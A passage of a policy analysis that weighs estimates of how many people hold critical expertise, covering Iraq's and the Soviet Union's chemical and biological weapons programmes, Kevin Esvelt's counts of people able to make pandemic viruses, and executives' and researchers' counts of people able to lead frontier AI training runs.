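Iraq built a chemical arsenal without anything like GosNIIOKhT. *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006), by United Nations inspectors, reports the programme's size in tonnes and munitions but gives no staff total. Iraq's army set up a small laboratory near Baghdad in 1971, partly to train a first group of chemists. Large-scale work began in 1981, after the start of the war with Iran. By the end of 1984 Iraq had made hundreds of tonnes of agent and supplied several thousand filled munitions to its forces.

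Iraq's chemical weapons programme operated as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. It needed foreign equipment and materials, and a pesticide company could order them without arousing much suspicion, especially as Iraqi farms did need pesticides. An outsider counting Iraq's weapons chemists from company records in the early 1980s would have found them listed as pesticide workers.

Iraq mostly copied methods that other countries had developed. Its chemists learned the basics from training abroad, conferences and published work, then had to work out in their own laboratories what the publications left out. This suggests that the size of GosNIIOKhT's staff is a poor guide to how many people another country would need, because much of that staff was there to invent new agents, and a country content with existing agents could do without most of those people.

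But Iraq's difficulties show that people at the production plants mattered too. Throughout its war with Iran, Iraq could not make agents good enough to store as a reserve, and after 1988 it put much of its effort into improving their quality. An American official and an ISTC official told Smithson that the critical talent in the Soviet programme was not at the production plants. That may be true of a programme whose research institute had already solved the manufacturing problems. A country in Iraq's position might have gained more from an engineer who had spent years making a stable product in quantity than from the chemist who first devised it, and a critical core that left out such engineers would be too small.

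At first Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. By 1995 the inspectors had evidence of much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes. The inspectors said that interviews with Iraqi scientists and technicians had exposed gaps in Iraq's declarations, and that defectors had supplied facts Iraq had left out. But they also relied on purchase records, seized documents, former suppliers and chemical samples, and concluded that only a combination of such methods could reveal undeclared work.

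## How many people had biological weapons expertise?

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 65,000 people, more than twice Tucker's figure for the chemical programme. Unlike the chemical figure, this one is broken down by employer. But almost all of this information comes from one source, Ken Alibek, who was deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992 and then moved to the United States. Biopreparat was a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business.

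### One man's totals

Smithson drew mainly on Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (1999). Jonathan Tucker credited Alibek for a slightly different version in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) attributes a third total to an unnamed former deputy chief of Biopreparat, almost certainly Alibek, who held the post from 1988 to 1992 and lived in Virginia.

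| Part of the programme | Smithson | Issues in Science and Technology | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, all staff | about 40,000 | some 40,000 | no figure |
| of whom scientists and engineers | 9,000 ("key") | about 9,000 | no figure |
| Military institutes | 15,000 at four sites | roughly 15,000 at five sites | no figure |
| Work on plant and animal diseases | 10,000 | about 10,000 "scientists" | no figure |
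| Academy of Sciences, health ministry, KGB and others | no figure | hundreds at the Academy, others uncounted | no figure |
| Total | roughly 65,000 | about 70,000 | 60,000 |

All three totals probably come from Alibek, within about a year of each other, but they differ by up to 10,000, as many people as the whole agricultural branch had. He may have remembered only a rough total, or the writers may have rounded differently. Later publications add no independent evidence. Tucker and Vogel took their 65,000 from Smithson, and Shalkovskyi credits a figure of 60,000 to a work by Tucker from 2000.

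The three large branches add up to exactly 65,000, which leaves nobody for the KGB, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and public culture, which Smithson also lists as parts of the programme. Tucker's total leaves about 5,000 people for them. Most likely Alibek was giving round numbers, each of which could be wrong by several thousand, so they are too rough to show the small branches.

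Double counting is harder to rule out. Biopreparat's 40,000 already includes the 9,000 scientists and engineers. Smithson's wording is unclear about whether it also includes the 10,000 people working on plant and animal diseases, but it probably doesn't, because Tucker places those workers in the Ministry of Agriculture.

Estimates of the number of sites also differ. Smithson describes Biopreparat as a web of about fifty facilities. In Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker counts 47 for all the non-military parts of the programme, and GAO also puts the non-military institutes at about fifty. If Tucker and GAO are right, Biopreparat had fewer sites than Smithson thought, and some of the 40,000 staff attributed to it may have worked for other ministries.

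Smithson also collected staff numbers for individual institutes from people who worked there, and these provide a partial check on the 40,000. Among Biopreparat's leading institutes in 1990, the virology centre Vector, in Siberia, had 4,000 staff, the microbiology centre at Obolensk, near Moscow, had 3,000, and the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations in St Petersburg had 500.

If the network had 45 sites, the other 42 would need to average about 770 people each to bring the total to 40,000. Two smaller institutes in and around Moscow had 480 and 600 people. So 40,000 is plausible but perhaps a little high, unless the production plants were larger than the research institutes.

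Even the staff numbers for individual institutes are uncertain. According to Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology, Vector lost an estimated 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994. It still had 2,000 staff in 1999, so it probably started with about 5,500, well above the 4,000 that Smithson lists for 1990.

Not everyone on these payrolls worked on weapons. Amy Woolf wrote in *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, a report for Congress, that the roughly fifty research and production centres devoted "either all or part of their work" to the programme. If half the work at an average Biopreparat centre was civilian, the network would have contributed the equivalent of 20,000 full-time staff to the weapons programme. Some people who contributed to weapons research did not know its purpose.

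### The military and agricultural branches

The figure of 15,000 for the military is the hardest to check. Alibek worked in Biopreparat, so his knowledge of the army's institutes may have been second-hand. According to an occasional paper from CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University, Biopreparat scientists learned some of what outsiders now know about the programme's planning from military scientists they worked with.

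American and British teams visited ten Russian facilities under a 1992 agreement, but Smithson reports that the visits stopped in 1994 and that Russia had still not opened four key military institutes. A total of 15,000 people would mean large but believable institutes, averaging 3,750 people each if there were four (nearly the size of Vector) or 3,000 if there were five (the size of Obolensk).

Russia is unlikely to supply a better figure. In September 1992 the government announced that it had cut the programme's funding by 30 per cent and its personnel costs by 50 per cent, but these percentages do not show how many people had worked there. After the Yeltsin years, Russia's official position became that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

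For plant and animal diseases, the main problem is whether the total counts only scientists. Smithson writes that the Soviets put 10,000 people to work in this field, while Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, writes that they employed 10,000 scientists. Smithson's version is more believable. One of the three leading centres, in Kazakhstan, had a staff of 150 before it laid off half of them. The plant disease institute at Golitsino, near Moscow, had 1,200 people in all jobs, so even if half were scientists, it would take about seventeen such institutes to employ 10,000. Shalkovskyi's two versions of the chemical total differ in the same way.

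### How many were scientists?

Smithson and Tucker both put the number of scientists and engineers in Biopreparat at 9,000, or 22.5 per cent of its staff. Smithson calls them "key" scientists and engineers, but Tucker does not, so it is unclear whether the 9,000 were all of the network's specialists or only the most important ones.

Scientists made up roughly 30 per cent of the staff at the Institute of Immunological Engineering at Lyubuchany, near Moscow, in 1999. Its staff of about 120 included 35 to 40 scientists, 60 engineering support staff and about 20 technicians and assistants. The share was similar at the Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow, a teaching institute with about 300 scientists among its 1,000 staff.

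Scientists probably made up a smaller share of the staff at Lyubuchany in 1990, when 480 people worked there. Officials at six biological institutes told GAO that they had let administrative and technical staff go to keep their senior scientists. Obolensk lost 54 per cent of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28 per cent of its scientists with doctorates, according to Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology, so the share of its staff with doctorates rose by more than half. If the share of scientists at Lyubuchany rose by the same proportion, it was about 20 per cent in 1990, close to Biopreparat's 22.5 per cent.

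This slightly favours Tucker's version, in which the 9,000 were all of Biopreparat's specialists. But the 9,000 also included engineers, and some of Lyubuchany's sixty engineering support staff may have been fully qualified engineers. If many of them were, Biopreparat probably had far more than 9,000 scientists and engineers, and Smithson was right to call the 9,000 "key".

If 22.5 per cent of the whole programme's 65,000 staff were scientists and engineers, it had nearly 15,000 specialists. That would still omit some people with dangerous knowledge. Tucker points out that technicians without doctorates also learned sensitive information about the weapons and the organisms used in them.

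### The 5,000 senior scientists

By 2000 US officials wanted to know how many of these people could still help another country. A senior official at the Moscow science centre told GAO there might be as many as 5,000 senior scientists "who could pose significant proliferation risks", and another 10,000 people with skills relevant to weapons. The official described the senior scientists as the programme's intellectual core and said many had doctorates or other advanced degrees.

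This definition is based on rank and education, not on what a senior scientist had to be able to do. The 5,000 could therefore include a laboratory head who had spent twenty years on one organism and knew nothing about producing it in quantity, and leave out an experienced production engineer without an advanced degree. The figure is at best a rough estimate of the biological critical core.

The summary at the front of GAO's report merged the two groups into "as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and researchers". That number came from one official at the science centre, who considered two-thirds of those people less worrying than the rest. Someone who read only the summary might attribute the number to the State and Defense departments, because the summary credits their officials with the assessment that the institutes' assets, including these people, were a threat.

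The official's 15,000 is close to the number of specialists the whole programme would have had if it had employed them in the same proportion as Biopreparat. The official may have been estimating how many scientists and engineers the programme had employed, with little allowance for those who had since emigrated or changed careers. But this agreement is weak evidence if the official also started from Alibek's totals.

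The science centre had paid for projects at more than thirty of the non-military institutes, but at least fifteen others had never received its money, and the military ones were closed to Americans. The official must have guessed how many senior scientists worked at the institutes the centre had never dealt with. The official also said "as many as" 5,000, which is an upper limit, and gave no lower one.

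Whether there were 5,000 or 15,000 people affected how much help each could expect. By the end of 1999, about 745 senior scientists, or 15 per cent of 5,000, had taken part in the US-funded biological projects at the science centre. The US government planned to spend about $220 million on the biological institutes over the next five years, roughly half of it to move scientists into civilian research.

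That comes to $22 million a year, or $4,400 for each of the 5,000 senior scientists and less than $1,500 each if divided among all 15,000 people. Senior scientists told GAO they earned $40 to $80 a month, or $480 to $960 a year, so either sum would have exceeded their salaries. But the money also had to pay for equipment and the American side of the projects.

### People who could do the work today

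The Soviet estimates cover people who worked for one state, while an estimate for today has to cover universities, hospitals and companies worldwide.

In 2021, Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could produce most known viruses for which researchers had published suitable laboratory instructions. He gave the estimate in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

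He started from records kept by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, from which he took it that more than two million people had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over the previous thirty years. He then assumed that one in twenty of them had the relevant basic training, and that one in twenty of those were practised enough to succeed:

2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

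Esvelt added that a similar number of technicians and students might have the same ability, which would bring the total to around 10,000. He did not count untrained people who might manage it with help from an AI model.

This is a *top-down estimate*, which starts from a large group and keeps an assumed share of it at each step, so errors in the shares multiply. If both shares were one in ten, the estimate would be 20,000, and if both were one in forty, it would be 1,250. Esvelt presented his shares as deliberately low but gave no survey or other measurement to support them.

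The starting figure of two million is also open to question. Esvelt told the subcommittee that 25 people a day earned such doctorates in the United States, or about 9,100 a year. At that rate, thirty years would produce about 270,000, which is about 14 per cent of two million. A year later he assumed that the United States trained about a third of the world's scientists in the fields that concerned him. If that share applied to all life science doctorates, the world total would be about 820,000, and the same two assumptions would give about 2,000 skilled people instead of 5,000. The discrepancy is large, but it may not be a mistake, because the two statements cover different fields.

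Esvelt's 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, gave a much higher number, "perhaps 30,000 individuals with doctorates". This time he started from the roughly 2,500 people who had earned virology doctorates in the United States over the previous twenty years. He thought at least three times as many scientists in more common fields, such as bioengineering and biomedicine, also worked with viruses and had the necessary skills. That made 10,000 Americans, which he multiplied by three to include the rest of the world.

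The result depends heavily on how many scientists from neighbouring fields he includes. If there were only twice as many of them as virologists, the world total would be 22,500, and if there were five times as many, it would be 45,000. He also assumes that everyone who earned a virology doctorate in the past twenty years still has the skills, including those who left laboratory work long ago.

Esvelt's estimates of 5,000 in 2021 and 30,000 in 2022 count somewhat different groups. The first was meant as a cautious minimum for people who could work with most known viruses. The second counted those who could follow "the most straightforward" instructions, which more people can do. The estimates were made only eleven months apart, so growth in the number of skilled people cannot explain the difference. Esvelt also gave a much lower minimum in the summary of the 2022 paper, writing that more than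 1,000 people would be able to produce a dangerous virus once someone had identified it.

Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Kevin Esvelt*, a page that collects a blog's references to him, gives a still higher figure of at least 38,000 people able to make an influenza virus. The blog had linked to Asterisk's interview with Esvelt, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*. The wiki doesn't show how the number was derived, so it adds little evidence beyond the 30,000 figure.

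Esvelt's figures cover people who would be able to make a pandemic weapon once someone identifies a suitable virus. He told Congress that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon at the time, because nobody had yet identified such a virus. He expects these people to be able to work alone, which would make every skilled individual a potential risk. In the Soviet programme, by contrast, thousands of specialists depended on one another.

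The main reason to think Esvelt's figures are too high is that someone with a doctorate and good instructions may still fail for lack of tacit knowledge. Esvelt replies that researchers now write their instructions to remove this obstacle and have broadly succeeded. He cites how quickly new laboratory methods spread to less skilled people. But methods can spread because experienced colleagues teach them, so this does not show that someone could learn them from written instructions alone.

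A better test would be to give a random sample of people with these doctorates a harmless task of similar difficulty and count how many complete it unaided. Neither of Esvelt's calculations uses such data. If one in ten of his 30,000 succeeded, 3,000 people would have the skills, and his warning that thousands could cause a pandemic would still hold. It would not hold if one in a hundred succeeded, because only 300 people would have the skills.

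Esvelt had a reason to favour a large number. He co-founded two organisations that work on preventing biological misuse, and he was asking Congress to stop funding research that tries to predict pandemic viruses. But he gave Congress the lower of his two estimates.

His figures also don't measure how many people would want to cause a pandemic. In the interview with Asterisk, Esvelt said he knew of only one person from history who would definitely release such a virus if active today. That person was Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training from Kyoto University, who started the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose chemists made sarin. Esvelt believes that any virologist with graduate training from Kyoto today would have the necessary skills. Endo worked on the programme with the cult's funding from 1990 until his arrest in 1995, and the programme is not known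 to have killed anyone. He lacked the instructions and laboratory supplies available today, so his failure is only limited evidence about what a virologist could do now.

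## How many people can lead the training of a frontier AI model?

Most estimates of how many people could lead the training of a frontier AI model fall between a few dozen and 1,000, and they come largely from executives who were trying to hire those people. A rough count based on the organisations that have trained such models gives about 200, though different assumptions can lower it to 25 or raise it to 1,000. Published figures for AI expertise range from a dozen people to hundreds of thousands, but the figures at the extremes describe something other than leading a training run.

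### Rao's couple of hundred

One often-repeated estimate comes from Naveen Rao, who ran the AI work at Databricks, a data and AI software company. An early version appeared in a March 2024 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Slashdot's *The AI Boom is Sending Silicon Valley's Talent Wars To New Extremes* (2024). Rao told the newspaper that Databricks had no trouble finding software engineers but lacked people who had trained large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT) from scratch, or who could help with problems such as hallucination, when a model presents made-up information as fact. He thought there might be only a couple of hundred such people.

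The first half of Rao's description, read literally, includes anyone who had trained a small language model in a university laboratory, and by 2024 there were probably more than a couple of hundred such people. The second half requires no experience of training models. Rao was describing the applicants he wanted, and only some of them could have led a frontier run.

In December 2024 an interviewer asked Rao whether he thought fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and he answered "Yeah" (The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024)). The interviewer chose the number, and Rao only agreed to it. His earlier answer of a couple of hundred is also under 1,000, so the two answers are consistent and don't show that the pool grew in the nine months between them.

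*Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, a Blaze Media essay by the engineer Stephen Pimentel, quotes Rao as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. Pimentel doesn't give a source for the quotation. Rao may have said it in another interview, but if it comes from the Wall Street Journal, it omits the people who could help with hallucination, whom the Journal's version included.

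Rao's estimate of a thousand people covers only researchers. He told The Verge that scaling up a model also takes "infrastructure talent", which he considered a separate and growing group, whereas finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James". A rival developer would badly need infrastructure engineers too, because a training run on thousands of chips can't finish without them. It is unclear whether the thousand includes a former employee, now at OpenAI, whom Rao called arguably the best programmer of AI chips in the world.

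### Luan's 150

David Luan, the head of an Amazon research laboratory, gave a more careful answer in August 2025, when Alex Heath of The Verge asked him how many people could conceive and build the training of a frontier model as a whole. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Luan says that the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" is "probably sub-150". He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable contributors if they worked alongside enough of the 150. Luan agreed with Heath that this probably made fewer than 1,000 people, and his own two numbers add up to about 650.

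Few people were better placed to judge than Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then ran Google's work on large language models, and later co-founded a start-up whose team joined Amazon. But he counted only people he would trust, which limited him to people whose work he knew. All those employers are American, and if he left out Chinese developers, the true total would be higher by the number of people who lead their training runs.

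Luan thought the group was small because a frontier model is a single product, so a choice made in pre-training can spoil something in post-training or make the finished model slow. In ordinary software, one person can build the save function while another builds cloud storage, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. He compared building a frontier model to a team sport, in which ten of the best players are worth more than a hundred average ones.

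That explains why few people get to lead a training run, but more people may be able to. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. On that account, many of the 500 contributors might be able to lead a run after one or two more attempts, if given the chance.

Other people in the industry give similar numbers. In 2025, eight sources told Reuters that between a few dozen and around a thousand researchers had made outsized contributions to large language models, with estimates varying by source (Gulf Times, *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*). Reuters didn't name the eight, so we can't tell whether they made their estimates independently or repeated figures they had heard at work. In *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (May 2026), Mealha wrote that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier systems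 at scale, which sounds like the same common estimate.

Pay is some evidence that such people are scarce. Sources told Reuters that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $542,000 in salary and shares. A company is unlikely to offer $20 million, about 37 times that average, to someone it could easily replace. But high pay may reflect a track record more than ability. A company about to spend heavily on computing would pay a great deal for someone who had already led a large run, even if thousands of others could have led it too.

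### Altman's handful and Zuckerberg's dozen

In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the television channel CNBC that rival companies were making enormous pay offers in the hope that a "medium-sized handful of people" might find the remaining ideas that lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He guessed that OpenAI could find "many thousands" of suitable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands in the world were capable of the work (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

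His guess is therefore at least a hundred times Luan's 150, and possibly a thousand times. One reason for the difference is that Altman was talking about discovering new ideas, which doesn't always take a large computer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide to develop about half of the technical innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Many university groups could afford that.

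Scher also notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A researcher with eight chips can't find out which of his ideas will work at scale. Altman's estimate and Luan's could both be roughly right if a great many people can have a useful idea but very few have the experience to judge whether it is reliable enough to build a huge training run around.

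Altman also had a reason to make the pool sound large. Meta had been offering his staff what he described as $100 million signing bonuses, and the departures would worry investors less if thousands of people could do the same job.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the smallest number. On the podcast No Priors, he argued that a company can make progress in AI with "a dozen or a couple dozen people", provided they are very strong (The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*). This is the minimum size of one team, so 200 people with the right mix of skills could fill eight teams of 24.

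Even the minimum seems too low if it is meant to cover all the work, since Meta's own paper on Llama 3 lists 559 authors. Zuckerberg presumably meant that a small group should make the main decisions while others prepare the data, keep the computers running and test the model. He was also spending heavily to recruit a small elite team, which would make little sense if headcount mattered more than skill.

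### The layers in a draft treaty

Scher was counting people for another purpose. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and he asks how inspectors could check a ban on frontier research. He puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI development at "thousands or tens of thousands". The figure comes from a draft international agreement that he and several colleagues wrote in 2025. Its notes on monitoring researchers describe several groups, each larger than the one before:

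- the people critical to frontier development, probably numbering in the hundreds
- about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies
- about 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences
- around a million employees of the companies that make AI hardware
- millions or tens of millions of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI

The estimate of hundreds is based only on an interview with Luan. According to the notes, it is commonly believed that a group of this size is critical, but they cite no one else, and Luan's answer was under 150. Getting to hundreds requires including some of his 500 contributors or assuming that his standard was too strict.

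The estimate of 5,000 starts from the contributor lists that companies publish with their models. Six of these lists contain 2,708 names in total. The remaining roughly 2,300 are a guess to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which had not published enough detail for a count.

The notes don't include a source for the figure of 70,000 conference attendees or the names of the conferences. A researcher who goes to three conferences a year might be counted three times. Many attendees are students or work on problems far from frontier models, and many engineers at the top companies never go, so the 70,000 and the 5,000 overlap only in part.

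The hardware figure of 896,000 is the entire staff of ten companies. More than half of them, 471,000, work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. The same source acknowledges that the core technical staff are a small fraction of the million and suggests that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. Those researchers could design or manufacture better chips, but there is no reason to think they could train a frontier model.

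Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, has 8 million users, and a popular online machine learning course has 4.8 million students, which gives a rough idea of how many people have basic knowledge. The world also has an estimated 47 million professional software developers. Very few of these people have worked on a large training run, so the 47 million figure is useful only as an upper limit on how many people a government might conceivably have to watch.

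In his 2026 paper, Scher calls tens of thousands "a reasonable overall estimate". He shows no calculation, but any figure between the 5,000 staff and the 70,000 attendees would roughly fit. His estimate is much higher than Luan's partly because, for an inspector, overlooking a capable person is a worse mistake than interviewing a harmless one. Scher also warns that a count of people will mean less if AI systems come to do most of the research.

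He also guesses informally that a ban would cut the effort put into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If the number of researchers fell in proportion, 20,000 would become 200 to 2,000. Even 200 is more people than Luan would trust to lead a run, but nobody knows whether anyone able to lead one would be among those who continued illegally.

| Whom the estimate covers | Number | Who gave it |
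|---|---|---|
| People capable of finding the ideas that lead to superintelligence | tens or hundreds of thousands | Altman, in Ma |
| Researchers relevant to frontier AI development | thousands or tens of thousands | Scher |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | about 5,000 | The draft agreement |
| Researchers who can build a new frontier model | under 1,000 | Rao, in The Verge |
| Leaders and extremely valuable contributors together | probably under 1,000 | Luan, in Heath |
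| An elite of researchers who have made outsized contributions | a few dozen to about 1,000 | Eight sources, in Gulf Times |
| Job candidates who have trained language models or can help with problems such as hallucination | a couple of hundred | Rao, in Slashdot |
| People to trust with a very expensive training run | under 150 | Luan, in Heath |
| A team strong enough to make progress | a dozen or a couple of dozen | Zuckerberg, in The Executive Brief |

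### What the contributor lists show

The six lists behind the figure of 5,000 are the nearest thing to a public head count of the people who build frontier models.

| Model | Developer | Country | Names listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | United States | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | United States | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | United States | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | 199 |
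| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | China | 168 |

The executives' figures can't include everyone who has helped to build a frontier model. Google alone credited more than 1,000 people with a single model, while Rao agreed that the world total was "under 1,000". Even if all of Luan's 650 people were on the six lists, they would be about a quarter of the names, so he evidently thought that most credited contributors were replaceable.

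The lists are also hard to compare because each company decides whom to credit. Google's list is nearly seven times as long as Moonshot's, but Google may have been more generous with credit. The American lists average 721 names and the Chinese ones 181, which might mean that Chinese teams are smaller, or only that the two groups of companies have different customs for giving credit.

The total of 2,708 includes some people twice. For example, someone who worked on Llama 3 at Meta in 2024 and on GPT-5 at OpenAI a year later would appear on both lists. The 5,000 figure is probably out of date, since the six models came out in 2024 and 2025 and several of the companies have grown a great deal since. Luan mentioned in passing AI employers that already had 3,000 people. Two companies of that size would together exceed 5,000, though he didn't say how many of the 3,000 were technical staff.

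A proper head count of AI researchers would be fairly easy to make, because company personnel departments already hold the information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes that companies report how many AI researchers they employ on each team, counting pre-training separately from work such as trust and safety, and excluding lawyers, marketers and engineers who build products on top of existing models. Outsiders could estimate some of these numbers from LinkedIn profiles. But Chan and colleagues say the existing data still has to be gathered, and they expect companies to regard some of it as sensitive.

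Even a perfect head count of specialists would not show how many of them could lead the training of a frontier model. If there are 5,000 technical staff, Luan's figure of 150 leaders would be 3 per cent of them. If he was too strict and the true share is 10 per cent, there would be 500.

### A count that starts from the organisations

A *bottom-up estimate* adds up named people, teams or institutes. For AI leaders, the obvious way to make one is to multiply the number of organisations that have trained a frontier model by the number of people in each who could lead a main part of the work, then add the people who have left such jobs.

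By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly the scale of the most powerful systems of 2024. Twelve developers made them. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half of the total. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu made two each, and NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each.

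Many of these developers don't disclose how much computing they used. Where it could, Epoch worked out the total from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Otherwise it inferred the total from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tested that method on models whose totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch labels its estimates for ten of the 33 models "speculative", but all ten belong to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which would still be among the twelve if those models were excluded.

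The list is less certain for developers near the threshold. Inflection's two models took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Aramco's and Huawei's about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A small error in these estimates could remove Aramco or Huawei from the list. All three developers used far less compute than the leaders. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 46 times the threshold. Someone who directed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP might struggle with a run fifty times as large, because far more machines can fail.

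Twelve is therefore a generous count of the organisations at the frontier in mid-2025. A stricter count would be five. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026) covers only what Epoch calls the largest frontier developers, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

A looser count might reach twenty developers. The twelve don't include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which made three of the six models with contributor lists, or Microsoft and Amazon, two of the companies Rao said he was always competing with for staff. Epoch also found 22 models that might have passed the threshold, but the evidence was inconclusive, and other developers may have passed it since.

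No public source gives the number of leaders in each organisation, so it has to be assumed. The work divides roughly into data, pre-training, post-training and computing infrastructure. If each area has a head and two senior people who could take over, an organisation has 12 leaders. A low estimate of one head per area and one person in overall charge gives five, and a high estimate of six capable people per area and one person in overall charge gives 25.

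Former leaders are hard to count. Some take an equivalent job at another company on the list and could be counted twice. Others start a company, join one that has never trained a frontier model, or stop working. According to Gulf Times, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, recruited 20 OpenAI employees before she announced her start-up in February 2025. Any of them who had led part of a training run would count as former leaders. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers who move for money, access to computing power and the freedom to pursue their own approach.

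Pimentel claims in Blaze Media, without a source, that 11 of the 14 people who wrote Meta's original LLaMA paper had left the company by 2025. If that rate were typical and Meta had replaced everyone who left, there would be 11 former leaders for every 14 current ones. Perhaps half of the 11 took similar jobs at other developers on the list, which would leave 5 or 6 uncounted former leaders for every 14 current ones. An assumption of one for every two is close to that. The LLaMA figure is weak evidence, since a paper's authors are not always leaders and LLaMA was a much smaller model than those on Epoch's list.

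With the middle assumptions, the calculation is:

12 organisations × 12 leaders = 144 current leaders
144 + 72 former leaders = 216 people

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values, then changes all three together.

| Assumption | Middle value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of organisations | 12 | 5, giving 90 people | 20, giving 360 people |
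| Leaders in each | 12 | 5, giving 90 people | 25, giving 450 people |
| Former leaders for each current one | 0.5 | 0, giving 144 people | 1, giving 288 people |
| All three together | 216 people | 25 people | 1,000 people |

The estimate depends most on the number of leaders in each organisation, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. If all three assumptions were wrong in the same direction, the total could be as low as 25 or as high as 1,000. That is less likely than one or two being wrong, so a range of about 90 to 450 seems reasonable. The range of 25 to 1,000 matches what the eight sources told Reuters, but this is weak support, because choosing different assumptions can easily produce either end.

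The estimate also unrealistically gives every organisation the same number of leaders, although OpenAI has trained eight of these models and Aramco one. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead have 25 leaders each and the other nine developers have eight each, there are 147 current leaders, almost the same as before, and about 220 including former ones.

The definition of a leader matters more. The 216 are people who could lead one main part of the work, whereas Heath had asked Luan about people who could conceive the whole training run. If each of the 12 organisations has two such people, the same method gives 24 current leaders, or 36 including former ones. Luan's figure of up to 150 is much higher, and the method would reach 150 only if each organisation had about eight. He may have been including people who had never led a whole run but whom he would trust to do so.

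A count based on jobs people have held misses those who could lead a training run but have never been asked, most obviously the senior contributors on existing teams. So 216 is better understood as an estimate of how many people have relevant experience of leading than of how many are able to lead. If half of Luan's 500 contributors could lead a run, the number able to lead would more than double, to about 470.

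### How the leaders are spread across companies and countries

Seven of Epoch's twelve developers are American, three are Chinese, one is French and one is Saudi. On the middle assumption of 12 leaders each, 84 of the 144 current leaders would be at American companies, 36 (a quarter) at Chinese ones, and 12 each at the French and Saudi ones.

That one-quarter share depends heavily on the method. None of the five largest developers that Epoch named in September 2026 is Chinese. Chinese developers made 4 of the 33 models above the threshold, or 12 per cent, and Chinese companies account for 20 per cent of the names on the six contributor lists. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to the twelve would give China 6 developers out of 15, or 40 per cent.

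The higher figures are probably closer to the truth. Epoch's threshold measures computing power, and a developer with few chips can still have excellent people. Epoch tested its method on two models below the threshold, DeepSeek-V2, which took a tenth of it to train, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 80 per cent. Yet in early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American systems, with about a tenth of the computing power, according to Pimentel. Luan cited DeepSeek as a team that had surprised the world by moving straight to a new way of training models. The people who did that could plausibly lead a larger run if they had the chips.

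Luan may have left such people out of his 150. If his estimate covered only American companies, and China has another 36 to 72 leaders (12 at each of three to six developers), the world total by his standard would be at most about 190 to 220.

The American leaders are concentrated in a few companies. Rao said he was always competing for staff with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Five of these seven American companies are on Epoch's list. If each of the five had 12 leaders, together they would employ 60 of the 84 leaders at American companies.

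A company's nationality is a poor guide to where its staff live and a worse one to their citizenship. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, and several LLaMA researchers left Meta to found Mistral in Paris. This would complicate a register that asked each state to declare its own experts. A French citizen who leads pre-training at an American company in London could appear on three countries' lists or on none.

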